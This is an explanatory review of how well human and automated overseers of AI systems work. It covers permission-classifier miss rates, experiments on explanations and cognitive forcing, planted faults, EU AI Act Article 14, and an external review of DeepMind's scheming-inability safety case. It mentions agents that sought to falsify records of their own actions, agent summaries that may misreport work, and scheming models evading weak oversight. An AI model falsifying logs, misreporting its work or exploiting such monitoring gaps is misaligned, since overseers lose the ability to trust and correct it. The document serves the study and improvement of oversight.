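In the last row, the classifier blocked about 30 percent of the unauthorised actions and 32 percent of the authorised ones. This gives a d' of roughly zero, so making the classifier stricter or more lenient would not have helped. The figures in the first row give a d' of about 3.6, although they come from two separate sets of actions.

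The tests measure different abilities. Recognising a clearly dangerous command takes knowledge of commands, which language models have in abundance. On AmPermBench, the classifier must work out how far a vague permission extends, which is where Anthropic had found most of the classifier's misses. Ji and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to a different workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's figures.

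Neither set of results gives the miss rate a typical user should expect. Ji and colleagues deliberately made every task ambiguous, and reasonable people could disagree about what some vague requests permit. Anthropic had only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent, and the sample includes only cases that somebody noticed. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the independent evaluation appeared in April.

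A developer who reads that auto mode blocks 89 percent of dangerous commands may correctly judge how well it protects her from obvious dangers but badly misjudge how well it handles her own loosely worded requests. It is unclear whether she would do better by approving each action herself, because Anthropic tested human reviewers only on a clearly dangerous command. She would at least know what she had meant, which the classifier has to infer from her messages.

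## Ways to correct overseers' beliefs and what they achieve

A developer who expects too much of auto mode could read how its classifier works and which requests it tends to misjudge. Many attempts to correct overseers' beliefs begin like this, by teaching people about the system. Others change the feedback people get, the way they reach a decision, or the duties that the law places on them and their employers. (Replacing the overseer with an automated check, or modelling an evaluator's beliefs during training, works around a false belief without correcting it.)

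A remedy can correct an overseer's belief, change their decisions, or do both. Researchers have to measure both to tell which happened, but they often measure only one.

### Teaching people how the system works

Safety engineers generally expect people with a more accurate mental model to be better overseers. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Whenever a writer pressed Tab, an AI assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

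Half of the writers first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained that a language model generates suggestions by continuing the text already on the page, and that the platform filters them before displaying them. Writers who saw the longer video correctly answered more questions about these inner workings, so it improved their mental models.

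But their letters contained more errors, measured by how many corrections per word the writing checker Grammarly proposed. The gap was about two thirds of a standard deviation. They had also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups were alike in most other respects. Both groups asked for suggestions and edited them about equally often, and their letters got similar grades for relevance, flow and tone.

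A pilot with eight people had found the opposite. Among those who had learned how the assistant worked, 11 percent of the accepted suggestions contained a mistake, compared with 22 percent among the rest. In groups that small, one careless writer could produce such a gap. The main experiment is better evidence, but it is still small, and more of the writers who saw the short video happened to be native English speakers (16 of 24, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one). Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of this difference on who accepted faulty suggestions, though with so few people they could easily have missed one.

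They suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so writers trusted it too much. Writers who heard in the video that the platform filters its suggestions may also have mistaken the filter for a quality check. Neither account is certain. Most writers in both groups noticed the mistakes, and those who knew more may have paid more attention to the content of suggestions than to their spelling.

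Knowing how a system works can help in other settings. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding it than drivers who knew only the controls, probably because they could predict when the system would not brake and they would have to. Knowing that a language model continues the existing text does not help a writer predict which of five suggestions is faulty. The video therefore changed the writers' beliefs, but not the ones their decisions depended on.

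### Showing people where the system fails

A more direct approach is to let people see the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in a 2008 experiment in which 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, though often still not enough. Participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked little. The experiment was too small to show reliably that the training also prevented wrong decisions.

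Watching an AI system fail is a slow way to learn its weaknesses, and a trainee may not see the kinds of failure that matter. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) instead told people how well a system performed on particular kinds of case. Their experiments had 225 participants and covered spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them recognise the system's failures and rely on it more when it outperformed them.

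These descriptions changed decisions, apparently by correcting beliefs about reliability. They resemble what the radiologist in an earlier example knew about her tool, that the bleeds it missed were close to the skull. Like her knowledge, they can become false when the system is updated. Someone also has to know where the system fails and describe those cases in terms an overseer can recognise. A radiologist can recognise bleeds near the skull, but a developer told that a system "sometimes misreads vague permissions" would be left wondering which of her requests are vague.

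Developers often try to help overseers by having the system explain each suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, listed the ingredients it had recognised, and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction for each replacement. A quarter of the time, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another.

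The worst ingredient was missing from the explanation's list, which was the clue people needed. Yet on these questions, people who saw the explanation picked the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people working without AI. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether explanations were better or worse than a suggestion alone, but they gave very little protection against wrong suggestions.

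### Displays that are easier to read

Even an overseer who understands a system well has to know what it is doing at any given moment. On a Boeing 777, short labels at the top of the main display show the autopilot's modes, away from the speed and altitude figures that pilots watch most. To find out what is controlling the speed, a pilot has to read the throttle's label and remember whether that mode controls speed. If it does not, they have to read and interpret a second label, then a third to confirm the autopilot is on.

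In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tried a simpler signal, a green border around the speed, altitude or heading figure to show what the automation was controlling. Twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a simulated landing approach with several unexpected mode changes, once with the ordinary display and once with the borders. On average they called out 3.5 changes with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the borders. They also found the task less mentally demanding with the borders.

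A border like this might have helped the pilot at San Francisco, because it should have disappeared from the speed figure when the automatic throttle stopped controlling speed. But Li and colleagues mainly tested whether participants noticed that a label had changed, and put much less weight on whether they understood what the change meant for the aircraft. Participants also did not have to fly, so the experiment cannot show whether the borders would have led to better decisions. Noticing an indication is not always enough, because pilots in the eye-tracking experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens sometimes saw a mode indication but did not work out its consequences.

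The same idea could help the developer who switches Claude Code to manual mode after forgetting that an old rule approves every shell command. The status bar currently shows the name of the mode. It could instead show who, if anyone, will review the next command. He would then see that nobody will, without having to remember the rule.

### Confidence and independent evidence

A system can also display its confidence. In their experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed some participants the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain, in addition to the explanation. These participants did no better than those who saw the explanation alone.

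Steyvers and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they matched the wording of a language model's explanations to its confidence. This corrected people's beliefs about which of the model's answers were doubtful, but did not make people's own answers more accurate. Such wording would also help only with models that are less confident when they are wrong, and GPT-5-mini's confidence did not fall when it was wrong on questions about deception.

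Overseers can avoid this dependence by gathering evidence independently of the system. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log of its actions. For example, if an agent claims to have reviewed every file in a folder, a short program could compare the folder's contents with the files the agent opened, although this would not show whether the agent had read them carefully.

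The best evidence that this kind of feedback improves decisions comes from a test by Wu and colleagues, in which an automated overseer made fewer errors of both kinds when it saw what a command had done in an isolated copy. People might benefit too, since the result of a command is usually easier to understand than the command. Grigorev, for example, would have learned more from a list of the databases deleted from a test copy than from the words "terraform destroy".

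Gathering independent evidence takes computing time and engineering work, and some actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, are hard to try out in a copy. The evidence also has to come from somewhere the agent cannot alter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, so checking against those records could have falsely reassured overseers.

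### Judging before seeing the advice

Another group of remedies changes how the overseer has to use her information, without changing the information itself. These remedies, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*, interrupt a quick, habitual decision and make a person think before she can continue. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

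Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried three forcing designs in their meal experiment. In the first, people chose an ingredient themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers pooled the three designs for their main comparison. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to replace.

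| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation with a forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people followed wrong advice a quarter less often. The designs did not raise accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that people also rejected slightly more good advice. Judging from the averages, people using these designs chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

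People given a forcing design seem to have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more willing to reject advice in general. If wrong advice is treated as the signal to detect, the same averages give a d' (a measure of how well people tell the two apart) of about 0.5 with a forcing design and 0.2 without one, though these figures are rough. People with a forcing design still did far worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

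Participants' stated trust in the AI was about the same with the forcing designs (3.7 out of 5) as without them (3.9), and the difference could be due to chance. So the designs changed decisions without measurably changing beliefs. This fits the earlier evidence that automation bias often has causes other than overestimating the system's reliability.

Deciding first is the best known of the three designs, but the differences between them were not significant, so the experiment does not show that it is the best. People found the system more complex with all three designs. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a developer who chooses a design by asking users what they prefer might choose a worse one.

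Forcing also takes time. The coding agents in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made about 61 tool calls per session, so a 30-second wait before each one would add about half an hour. Such pauses make more sense for a few important decisions.

Approving an agent's plan is one such decision, because it affects many later actions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. A second had to say how the result would change if a step were different. A third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

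According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance. People who answered them did accept faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" questions, not with no questions. They also changed their minds more often about whether the AI's work was ready to use, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between participants and tasks.

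Taken at face value, a further analysis of accuracy with the same adjustments shows that the questions about assumptions made people less accurate. But it also shows people doing better on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones, the reverse of the raw figures. Ghosh and colleagues may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in that analysis, in which case it would favour the questions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that forcing questions improve either beliefs or decisions about plans.

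Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, but the people who answered them accepted the most faulty work. As in the meal experiment, people's preferences were a poor guide to what protected them.

### Fewer and larger approvals

Overseers might also make better decisions if they had fewer to make. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. A reviewer would see how the changes fit together and could make one careful judgement instead of many hurried ones. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they think more carefully about larger decisions, though they may not catch more dangerous actions.

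Grouping actions has its own risks. If the agent has already acted, a review can only help with reversible changes. An overseer can also miss the one action that matters in a large approval. If Grigorev had approved the deletions one at a time instead of in a single command, he might have noticed a resource that belonged to the live site. A larger approval is safer if it comes with a list of everything it covers. Grigorev had asked to see such a list before any deletion.

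### Planted faults

If overseers stop looking because they almost never find anything, an employer can plant known errors in an agent's output for them to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this as a way to check whether people catch errors. When someone misses a planted error, the employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

The closest thing to a trial of planted faults is the letter-search experiment by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues. Adding targets to that simple task probably changed both how common people thought targets were and how many they found. It is not known whether planted faults would work for agents' commands.

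Planting too many faults can replace one false belief with another. Suppose that one action in 200 is harmful, as in the first section's example. To make one in ten actions look harmful, an employer would have to plant about 21 faults for every 200 real actions. An overseer who mistook that rate for the real one would behave like the suspicious overseer in that example, who did worse than no overseer.

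Planting fewer faults would do much better. If the employer planted one fault for each real one, and the overseer came to believe that faults were twice as common as they really were, the total loss over 10,000 actions would be about 2,360, compared with 2,157 for an overseer with an accurate belief and 4,482 for one who thought harm was extremely rare. These figures exclude the time spent on the planted faults and are calculated for an overseer who reads every request.

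Telling her the true rate would avoid the false belief. She would still have a reason to read, because she would know somebody was counting her misses. The planted faults would then work mainly as an incentive.

Planted faults would also correct an employer's beliefs about the overseer. If she catches 14 of 20, her real catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 46 and 88 percent. That range is wide, but without planted faults the employer would have no figure, because nobody counts the real errors that everyone misses.

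Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take. If people spend less and less time on each request but approve just as many, they may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to judge staff for other purposes. Overseers may also learn to catch the planted faults without getting better at catching real ones. A planted command must never run, so in its experiment Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw.

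### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act turns some of these remedies into legal duties. It requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this work must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
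- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly.

They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system.

Article 14's first and third duties concern overseers' beliefs about the system, while the second concerns a belief about themselves. A warning about automation bias is easy to give, but there is little reason to expect it to achieve much alone. Skitka and colleagues warned their students that the computer could be wrong, and many followed it anyway. Article 14 would be more effective if providers complied by describing where a system fails and designing displays that make its state obvious. But it requires that overseers be able to understand the system, and sets no test of whether they do.

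These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. For AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices such as the radiologist's tool for flagging bleeding on head scans, they begin on 2 August 2028. Annex III does not list software development, so Article 14 would usually not cover a developer's ordinary use of a coding agent.

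All the rules in the EU AI Act were originally due to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The law presumes that a system built to those standards complies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management. Providers still have no agreed standard for making a system understandable to its overseers.

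The July law also weakened a more general duty. The Act had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to help those staff learn about it.

Article 14 is not yet in force, so nobody can say whether it changes what overseers believe or decide. To tell later what difference its duties made, researchers would need to measure overseers' beliefs and decisions before those duties begin.

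### Dividing the work of oversight

One person can seldom learn everything Article 14 expects an overseer to understand. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight into at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. In *systemic oversight*, developers or safety staff study many cases together and retrain or redesign the system if its performance declines. In *compliance oversight*, an officer ensures the organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations, for example by ordering retraining based on patient reports.

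This matters for overseers' beliefs because each layer has evidence that the others lack. If the radiologist's tool starts missing 12 bleeds in 100 instead of 8, she may never notice, because she sees one scan at a time. A safety officer who looks at 1,000 confirmed bleeds would find about 120 misses where he expected 80, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But the radiologist's decisions will improve only if he tells her, so Gaube and colleagues include communication between the layers in their framework.

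Human oversight can have three aims. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is *error detection*, in which a person spots the system's mistakes and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is *synergy*, in which a person relies on the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone. An organisation that wants only handover may need little more than a reliable alarm, but one that wants synergy needs overseers with accurate beliefs about which cases the system gets wrong.

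Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting these choices and apply it to several fields. Filling it in can reveal that an organisation never decided what each person was supposed to know, but it does not show that the overseers' beliefs are correct.

### A safety case that relied on oversight

Developers sometimes make the same omission when they argue that a model is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

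The argument relied partly on the assumption that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as good as the best humans at hiding its actions, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini was not.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object that the argument doesn't adequately specify what the oversight involves in practice. They also doubt the comparison with employees, because AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, many copies can fail in the same way at once, and the systems may produce more output than people can review. The people reviewing that output are subject to automation bias,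 alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model.

The reviewers give examples of severe harm that required no hiding. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming AI could do the same on purpose, but they undermine the assumption that ordinary oversight stops anyone who is not highly skilled at concealment.

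The review has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' bias in the other direction. DeepMind had already raised some related doubts. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case when deciding to release the model or meant it only as research.

Their complaint about oversight is still strong. A developer who assumes that people will notice a problem can be as mistaken about the overseers as an overseer can be about the AI. In Anthropic's experiment, the assumption that a person's approval protects against clearly dangerous commands would have been wrong about 86 percent of the time. The review may have changed some readers' beliefs about Gemini's safety case, but it doesn't show that DeepMind changed a decision.

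### Whether such duties shift the blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

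The objection applies to duties to understand a system as well as duties to watch it. Suppose the radiologist's tool misses a kind of bleed that nobody had warned her it could miss. If the law expects her to understand the tool's limitations, the miss can look like her failure, although the manufacturer was in a much better position to know about them.

One reply is that Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, who has to build a system that people can oversee. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, and they divide the work among people with different information and authority. On this view, if the radiologist was never told about the weakness, whoever should have told her is at fault.

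This answers the complaint about blame better than the complaint about ability. An overseer may still let errors through even if the provider supplies accurate documentation and a clear display. The writers who understood their assistant better accepted more of its faulty suggestions. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it. That would put the burden of proof on the institution instead of the overseer.

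Planted faults could supply part of that evidence. A hospital could insert scans with known bleeds that the tool had missed and count how many its radiologists caught. If they caught too few even with good training and enough time, the hospital would know that their oversight could not make up for the tool's errors. It could no longer reasonably blame a radiologist for the next miss, and would have to decide whether to keep using the tool.
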